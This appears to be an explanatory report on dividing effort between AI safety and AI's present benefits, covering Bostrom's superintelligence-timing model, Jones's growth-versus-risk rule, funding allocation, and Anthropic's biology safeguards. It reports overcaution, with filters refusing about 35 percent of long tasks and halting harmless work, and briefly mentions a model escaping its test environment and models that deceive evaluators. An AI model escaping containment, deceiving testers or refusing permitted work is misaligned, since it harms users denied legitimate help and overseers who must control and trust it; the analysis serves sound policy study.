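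The same reasoning applies to collaboration between people and AI, where the total benefit may be enormous. Harris (2026), in *The Generational Force Hollowing Out the Economy*, expected spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, and many firms already buy AI tools for their staff. Suppose a government spends $100 million on subsidies for such tools, and $90 million goes to firms that would have bought them anyway. If each remaining dollar brings $4 of benefit, the $100 million programme adds only $40 million of benefit, even if the tools do far more good in total.

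Public money can do much more where firms have little reason to invest. Suppose a $10 million trial of an AI screening method has a one in five chance of leading to changes that save 200 lives. The trial would save 40 lives on average, at $250,000 each. A $10 million safety project would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8.5 million to save as many Americans. Nobody can check whether a project has achieved that small reduction, though a health service can count the lives its screening saves.

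The government's test is also a low standard for a donor who can spend money anywhere. At $10 million a life, a $100 million project passes if it saves ten lives on average. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money would save about 20,000 people. To match that, a safety project would have to cut about 1 in 400,000 from the chance that all eight billion people die. Jones's calculation is about what a government should spend to protect its own citizens, so it doesn't include this comparison.

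Computing power is often the scarce resource inside an AI company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from research into more capable models. If it comes from customers, people have less AI to work with now. In Gan's main scenario, giving up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over about 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts out smaller. Taking computing power from capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice when that research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company could do more safety research while taking less from its customers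 if it slowed the development of its next models, though customers would then wait longer for whatever those models could do.

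## Counting the benefits that caution would delay

Slowing AI down can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a regulator takes two extra years to approve it, about 2,000 people die whom a faster decision would have saved. A regulator who fears blame has a reason to wait too long, since newspapers would name the victims of a faulty tool, but nobody can identify the people who die because of a delay.

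The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most ambitious version of this argument. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject did much to spread worry about AI catastrophe, so the new argument shocked some of his admirers.

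### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. Anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

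The working paper counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but preventing later generations from existing does not make it worse. Everyone alive now will die eventually anyway, so what matters is how many years they get.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

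(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival must be more than 2.9 percent, so x can be as high as 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x could be no higher than 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit is based on average life expectancy. At a risk of 90 percent, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, but there would be a nine in ten chance of everyone dying the same day. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he refines the calculation in several ways.

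### How long to wait

The most important refinement is that safety research can lower the risk before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but they had only an even chance of surviving a launch, so the wait costs them about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at first. It becomes less so as the risk falls, because a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller gain. The best delay is

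t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk and r is the rate at which research lowers it (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. The answer is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be 3.9 years, because the risk would fall quickly. If it removed 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch immediately, even at a risk of 50 percent, because waiting would achieve so little. The best delay is longest between these extremes, or when the initial risk is very high.

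Bostrom then accounts for three features of people's preferences. The table adds them one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and assumes that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The delays are Bostrom's figures. The last column applies the same preferences to the original choice between launching now and never launching.

| Refinement | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Best delay if it starts at 80% | Highest risk at which now is better than never |
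|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the last column. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining lifetime about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If life after the launch is better, people lose more by waiting, so the delay gets shorter. The last refinement lengthens it again, because someone who gains less from each additional century has less reason to risk the next few decades to get it.

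If the risk starts at 5 percent or below, launching at once is best in every row. Even with all the refinements, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21 percent. Many people who consider themselves relaxed about AI would not accept a one in five chance of killing everyone.

The average also hides a conflict between groups. A healthy 30-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch, but many 85-year-olds can't. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should involve a shorter delay. This is probably the most uncomfortable part of the argument for people who favour caution, since many of them also believe in helping the worst off first.

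### Moving fast, then pausing

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study that system and use it in their work. Progress would slow again once the easiest problems were solved. A pause just after such a system arrives would therefore reduce the risk more than a pause of the same length now.

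In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, drops to 25 percent for another year, and returns to 5 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If developers could choose when to reach the capability, they should reach it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. By the same figures, the risk at launch would be about 26 percent instead of 20 percent, but people would get the benefits five years earlier.

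Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, for which there are no data. The burst seems plausible if researchers can safely examine a very capable system, but whether they can is disputed. In 2026, a model much less capable than the systems Bostrom has in mind escaped its sealed environment during testing at OpenAI. If a superintelligent system could deceive or escape the people testing it, the most dangerous time might come before the pause had achieved anything.

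Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If governments impose one too early and nothing happens, people may refuse another when it would help. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance abruptly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, and a regime strict enough to enforce it everywhere could become oppressive.

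He considers a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, well short of the 1.3 years in his scenario. Longer pauses would need agreement between companies or governments, which would bring back several of the dangers he lists. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

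Most of these dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some also apply to doing nothing. For example, AI companies already compete, and armed forces already want their products. The list is useful to someone drafting a treaty, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the dangers are, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

### Jones on income and longer life

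Charles Jones, whose spending calculation appeared earlier, had already asked how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, starts with higher incomes rather than longer lives. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains the model for non-economists. A society can switch on an AI that makes everyone richer each year but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and can switch it off at any time. It should stop when

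value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. The growth rate is then 10 times the risk. Surveys suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Because six is less than 10, the society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so the value of a year of life rises relative to yearly consumption until that ratio, too, reaches 10. How quickly that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

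| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

These figures follow from the rule and the assumptions above. Both societies face the same AI, but the first accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become enormously rich, while the second stops after becoming about 60 percent richer. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right-hand side would be 5, below the starting value of 6, and neither society should switch the AI on.

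For the second society, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now, so people would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. They would accept less if ordinary economic growth would make them richer anyway. With the first society's preferences, infinite consumption has infinite value, so people would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which is a good reason to distrust those preferences at extreme levels of wealth.

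Jones then supposes that AI can lengthen life, which greatly increases the risk people should accept. Someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year has a life expectancy of 100 years. If they discount the future by 1 percent a year, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at full value. If AI halves their chance of dying, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. They should accept up to a 25 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for that gain, even if AI does nothing for their income.

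Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, because years of life are also what the risk threatens to take away. Higher output in offices could therefore justify only a small risk to everyone's life, at least for people in rich countries whose preferences resemble the second society's. Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk depends on the medical benefits.

### Objections and replies

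The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's new paper abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers little besides their well-being, although many of them also care about what happens after they die. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an easy way out, since Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

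Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and he thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. In earlier papers he took the opposite approach and gave great weight to future generations. He also argues that governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

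That last reply is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A government can care much less about future people than about present ones and still think it matters whether there are any. One reader tested how much a moderate concern of this kind changes the results by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the people making the sacrifice could still expect around 1,000 more years of life. The recommendation to hurry therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight. Bostrom acknowledges this in his preface, where he warns that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

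Another reader called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, since a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch look best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. The exact figure hardly matters with discounting, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, a billion years are worth only slightly more than 1,400 years.

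The chance of getting any extra years matters much more. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of lengthening life, and people otherwise live as long as they do now. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and if every year counts equally, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 77 percent. If people instead discount the future by 3 percent a year, it falls from 44 percent to 7 percent. Someone who doubts life extension and discounts the future at that rate could therefore accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still refuse a 10 percent risk.

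The extra years might also go to only some people. If a tenth of humanity got the treatments, the average would again be 176 years, but the other nine-tenths would bear the risk and gain no extra life. Bostrom discusses at length who gains from an early launch, but in his formulas everyone gets the same longer life. He sets aside whether some countries or companies would benefit more than others.

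Häggström's objection about consent is harder to put into numbers. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, and if it fails, only the patient dies. A company that launches superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who never agreed, including children and people who don't want a 1,400-year life. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree. In the Politico poll in September, more Americans wanted a pause in development than wanted it to continue. That was one question in one country, but it doesn't suggest that a majority favors taking the risk.

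Bostrom told a reader who made a similar point that working out the trade-offs is separate from deciding who should choose. A surgeon can calculate the odds and still leave the decision to the patient. Bostrom adds that the decision will probably not be made in the fairest way, so it is worth knowing which direction to push. The distinction is sound, but it means that the surgery comparison shows only why someone might reasonably accept a large risk, not that anyone has the right to accept it for everybody else.

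The same problem appears in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that, under the simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97 percent of people for certain if the remaining 3 percent got 1,400 years each. Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise, and that the simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed. He also thinks that killing a randomly chosen group may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. That distinction is a better defence for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that switches on a system it believes has a one in five chance of killing everyone.

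Häggström worried that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead at Anthropic. Seven months after the paper appeared, Amodei called for companies to slow down, while still arguing that AI could cure most major diseases. Someone can take the harm of delay very seriously and still conclude that some delay is justified.

### Studying a danger without delaying anything

Bostrom's argument concerns when to launch superintelligence, but the complaint about distraction concerns what people think about and fund. A laboratory can study how an AI might deceive its users while a school uses another AI to teach algebra. If the research finds nothing alarming, it may have delayed only the other work its researchers would have done.

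In Bostrom's model, better safety research can bring the benefits sooner. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and research cuts the remaining risk by half each year instead of a tenth, the best delay before launch falls from 9.4 years to 3.9. The risk at launch also falls, from about 19 percent to 3. At 62 million deaths a year, launching five and a half years earlier could save over 300 million lives if superintelligence would prevent most deaths. Companies under pressure from competitors might not wait 9.4 years anyway. Better research would then save fewer lives by shortening the delay and more by making the launch safer.

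Safety tests can shorten or lengthen the wait before an AI system is launched. In one scenario, they cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because decision-makers no longer have to delay a system that keeps passing. In another, they double the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15 percent to 11.5. In both scenarios, the people in the model are better off with the test results. A donor who accepts Bostrom's view of the benefits therefore has a reason to fund safety research, especially research that would give a clear answer quickly.

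The benefits he counts also differ from those people get by working with AI today. A pause would delay treatments that only a more capable AI could discover, which would be a large loss if they are near. But it would leave existing software in use, including the tools in the Swedish mammography trial and the Kenyan clinics, so the value of better-run classrooms and clinics can't be counted as part of that loss.

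Progress in medicine would even reduce what people lose by being cautious. Bostrom considers a case where death rates fall sharply after superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone launches it. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 if people also discount the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. People who expect to live longer have more time to wait for a safer launch. Doctors and scientists who use existing AI to develop better treatments would therefore weaken the argument for hurrying.

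Caution threatens these everyday benefits when it leads to badly aimed rules. Bostrom's list of dangers includes regulation that adds paperwork and slows useful applications without reducing the serious risks. If a law meant for superintelligence also delayed the diagnostic tool by two years, 2,000 people would die without making human extinction any less likely.

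## Dividing effort between the two aims

A foundation with $10 million to give away this year can't wait for researchers to agree on the probability of catastrophe, and neither can a research director with five posts to fill or a minister deciding what 20 officials should work on. They can still divide their effort sensibly using rough estimates, as long as they compare particular projects instead of asking which cause matters more.

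### Listing the options

The options need to be specific enough to price. "AI safety" and "AI in schools" are too broad to compare, but a funder can compare spending $1 million on testing whether models deceive their evaluators with spending $1 million on trying an AI tutor in 40 schools. Keeping the money until next year is another option to compare.

The next step is to note who already pays for each option and whether they would continue without help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looks at which safety research the companies are likely to do themselves, which a donor should know before paying for more of it. It suggests that funders also ask how promising the research is, whether it might bring other benefits or do harm, and whether the institution is well placed to do it. Universities, for example, may be particularly good places to study how models work internally.

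The next step is to estimate what another $1 million would add, because a cause that does great good overall can still do very little with extra money. The table shows how a foundation might fill this in, using illustrative entries. A real list would need evidence for each entry.

| Option | Who already pays | What the next $1 million might add | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised AI tools for offices | The firms that use them | Little, since most firms would buy them anyway | Collaboration |
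| Independent trial of a diagnostic tool | Research councils and charities, rarely vendors | Evidence that every clinic can use | Collaboration |
| Tests of whether models deceive evaluators | AI companies and a few charities | A team that doesn't depend on the companies | Safety |
| Methods for catching an AI's mistakes | Universities and some AI companies | Trials with doctors or programmers | Both |
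| Campaign to pause the training of new models | A few charities | Hard to predict | Safety, at the expense of later benefits |
| Campaign to exempt AI tools from safety tests | Companies that sell the tools | Little, since the companies can afford it | Collaboration, at the expense of safety |

If an option damages the other aim, that damage counts against it. A foundation that pays for a pause campaign should subtract the value lost if the pause delays treatments, even if a different department handles its health grants.

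The last step is to set a date for review. Models change every few months, but a researcher can't plan a project around a six-month contract. One solution is to keep existing promises and review only the uncommitted money, perhaps twice a year, and sooner if results come out from a large trial or another major funder leaves the field.

### A small example with diminishing returns

Suppose the foundation gives a share x of its money to safety and the rest to collaboration, and that the good it does is

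a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x)

The weights a and b measure how much the foundation expects each aim to gain from the money it receives. The natural logarithm, ln, makes returns diminish in a simple way, because each doubling of an aim's money adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $4 million to $8 million.

The next dollar for safety adds good in proportion to a/x, and the next dollar for collaboration in proportion to b/(1 − x). If one is higher, the foundation should move money towards it. The best division makes them equal, which gives

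x = a / (a + b)

With a = 3 and b = 2, safety gets 60 percent, so the foundation spends $6 million on safety and $4 million on collaboration. If it instead spent $9 million on safety and $1 million on collaboration, the next dollar would do six times as much good in collaboration as in safety.

Each aim gets something unless its weight is zero. That result comes from the formula, in which the first dollar is enormously valuable because nobody else has spent anything. In practice other people have, and the answer can change completely. If others already spend S on safety and C on collaboration, and the foundation has M to give, its best gift to safety is

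a / (a + b) × (S + C + M) − S

If the answer is negative, the foundation should give safety nothing. If it is more than M, safety should get everything.

| Others already spend on safety | Others already spend on collaboration | Foundation gives to safety | Foundation gives to collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $6 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $1 million | $9 million |
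| $30 million | $5 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The foundation has the same values in every row. An outsider who saw it give everything to collaboration might conclude that it doesn't take catastrophe seriously, when it only thinks other donors have done enough about it. Foundations should also talk to one another, because two that notice the same gap may both fill it.

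The weights are the hardest part to set. Suppose the safety weight of 3 is based on a 10 percent probability of catastrophe and changes in proportion to it. If nobody else is spending, safety's share falls from 60 percent to 13 percent when the probability is 1 percent, and to about 1.5 percent when it is 0.1 percent. This division is far more sensitive to the probability than most budgets are.

There is some evidence for diminishing returns in research. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, found them when funders concentrated grants on fewer researchers. But a single project can have increasing returns. Half the money for a screening trial may pay for too few patients to give a clear result, in which case the second half is worth much more than the first. A donor with $1 million will often do better to fund one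 project fully than to give each aim $500,000 for the sake of balance.

### Work that serves both aims

Some projects could be funded from either budget. Suppose one does 60 percent as much for safety as the best safety project, and 60 percent as much for collaboration as the best collaboration project. If the foundation values those two best projects at 1 each, the joint project scores 1.2 and should be funded first. At 30 percent each, it would score 0.6 and rank below both. Almost any applicant can describe their work as serving both aims, so the foundation needs to ask how much it does for each.

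Testing whether AI is reliable is a good use of effort because it could serve both aims. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that forecasts of extinction could guide policy, give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded physicians with false alerts. Independent testing before the sale would have helped patients. Testers who have seen such failures might also be harder to mislead about a more dangerous system.

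The best evidence that such testing improves collaboration comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiment with hotel reviews and birds. They gave people an AI's suggestions and also told some of them which kinds of item the AI handled badly. Someone has to test the AI to learn this. The information could raise accuracy, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong.

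Tools for checking AI output could also save a lot of time. A scientist who saves seven hours a week with AI and spends a quarter of them checking its work would get back more than 50 minutes a week from a tool that halved the checking time. Mathematicians already have such a tool, Lean, which let Alman and Vassilevska Williams concentrate on understanding and extending Claude's algorithm. Most fields have nothing comparable, and experiments on the most obvious substitute, having the AI explain its answers, have given mixed results.

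The value of these tools for preventing catastrophe is less certain. A tool that catches accidental mistakes may fail against a deceptive model, which could favour errors that the tool misses. A donor who mainly fears deception should ask whether the developers have tested the tool on models trained to deceive.

Defences against misuse protect the benefits of AI by keeping the places that use it running. A hospital that loses its computers to an attack can't use diagnostic software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its strongest models to find and repair weaknesses, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the project has helped secure critically important software. That is the company's own account, and nobody seems to have measured how much disruption the repairs prevented.

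*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes the broader claim that building autonomous systems to outperform people is both unproductive and dangerous, because it neglects ways of augmenting people and concentrates power among a few engineers. If so, steering AI towards augmentation would serve both aims. The point about power still seems strong, but the claim that autonomy is unproductive is harder to defend now that a model has discovered the 3SUM algorithm. Keeping a person involved also doesn't make an AI safe if that person can't spot its mistakes.

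### Present AI as a cause of later catastrophe

Reducing the harm AI does today might also lower existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which might not destroy humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

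They describe several ways that AI that already existed in 2022 could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and choosing what holds their attention can also spread falsehoods. In a pandemic, people who believe those falsehoods may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. Competition between countries over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers, push developers to neglect safety, and take money and attention away from other dangers. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

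None of these routes requires a superintelligent machine, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still accept the argument. The argument also weakens the division between present and distant harms that both camps tend to assume. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer it as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much any route adds to the risk, so a project against vaccine falsehoods might lower the chance of extinction by a useful amount or by almost nothing. For now, a funder should support such a project mainly for its effect on the present harm, and treat any reduction in existential risk as a bonus.

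The argument applies less well to Mollick's concerns. Better AI tutoring wouldn't obviously ease an arms race, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people respond to pandemics and other dangers.

### Where the aims conflict

An AI company can't use the same chip to run a safety experiment and serve a customer at once. Gan starts with a company that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. If the company is to move computing power from customers to safety, it is better in the model to do so early. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less while AI models are weaker and computing power is scarcer.

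Companies have already made promises of this kind. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible for that research the following year. A regulator could make such a promise binding. In Gan's model, fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also makes AI more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell when that exception applies, because distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than measuring how much computing power a company uses.

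For a funder considering a campaign to pause the training of new models, the two aims conflict because of the campaign's effects, so the size of the grant is a poor measure of the harm it could do. A $1 million campaign could do far more than $1 million of harm if it delayed an important drug by a year, though it could also be worth far more than that if it prevented a catastrophe.

### Who bears the cost of a safeguard

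Restricted access is the conflict that users notice most. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, at the same price per word as Fable.

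The earlier version, Fable 5, shows how such safeguards can hinder legitimate research. When Anthropic released it in June, automated filters blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model. The company's tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. But legitimate research can look much like weapons development, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

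Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they affected some work more than others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running a test of long tasks found that the model refused about 35 percent of them, flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work.

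In August, Anthropic rewrote the filters' rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that they then blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Patients could ask about their lab results again, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for drug development.

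That update is a good example of safety work that increases the benefits of AI. However, the 85 percent figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through, and Anthropic says only that the new filters still generally catch them. The company also argues that starting with crude filters let it release the model weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for good ones. If that is right, the first filters delayed access for biologists but let programmers and most other users have the model sooner.

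By November the safeguards seemed to reduce average performance only slightly. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a score of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos, and attributes the difference to the safeguards. These averages include many tasks the safeguards don't affect. The company gives only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design, so readers can't compare the two models in the fields where a researcher limited to Fable would probably lose most.

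Approved organisations face drawbacks too. They have to apply, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety, which a hospital with confidential records might not accept. They can also lose access. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains*, notes that government directives had previously forced the company to withdraw both versions.

The safeguard benefits everyone a biological weapon might kill, most of whom will never use either version. The burden falls mainly on biologists and security researchers without approval, and on patients who would have benefited from their work. A university hospital can probably prove its credentials more easily than a three-person laboratory. A foundation could make the burden fairer by paying for an independent service that vets small laboratories, which would recover some of the lost benefits without opening Mythos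 to everyone.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object to dividing the debate into people who fear superintelligence and people who want to protect the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want a broad set of defences against its risks. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than what AI is capable of will.

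Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some technologists predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs, and the discussion usually ends there. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. This is useful advice for the collaboration budget because it directs money to the slowest step.

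On the safety side, they call resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, even when somebody misuses an AI or a company fails to control one. Backup systems for a power grid are an example. Making models pursue the right aims is only one part of their plan, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

They have just founded an organisation to do this work, which gives them an interest in calling it neglected. They also don't compare spending on resilience with spending on other defences. But they have some independent support. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the operators of America's critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it.

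The same finding supports the main objection, that resilience may come too slowly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent on a simulated robotics test and that its immediate successor scored 64.9 percent. A score can more than double from one version to the next, while a power company may need years to replace its control systems. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on giving AI the right aims.

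Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, which could give early warning if AI begins to automate its own development. They also accept that slowing change can give people more time. But a warning helps only if people can act on it in time, and backup generators would not protect anyone from a system that could defeat every human defence.

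A funder should therefore ask how long each measure takes. Volunteers can repair a widely used program in weeks, and a hospital can practise working without its computers within months, but a national system for detecting new pathogens takes years to build. A funder who expects a jump in capabilities by 2028 should favour the quick measures and research on controlling AI, and perhaps a slowdown that gives the slower measures time to finish. The slower measures can receive more if the funder expects gradual change.

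### Signs of a bad division

An argument about how to divide money between the two aims is suspect if nobody can name what the money would otherwise buy. A director who says that safety research takes money from education should be able to name the school project that would get it. If the money would go to a new headquarters instead, cutting safety research would not help education. People who defend a safety budget should likewise be able to name the best project they turned down.

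Another is a budget that stays the same when the estimates behind it change. In the worked example, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent cut safety's share by more than three-quarters. A foundation might have good reasons to move more slowly, such as promises to its researchers. But if no result from a trial or a safety test could change the division, the foundation is probably using its estimates to justify a choice it had already made.

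Ridiculing one budget to defend the other is also a bad sign. Dismissing safety researchers as fantasists doesn't show that the next tutoring trial will help students learn algebra. The fact that extinction would matter far more than tutoring is a reason to fund a safety project instead only if that project has a real chance of making extinction less likely.
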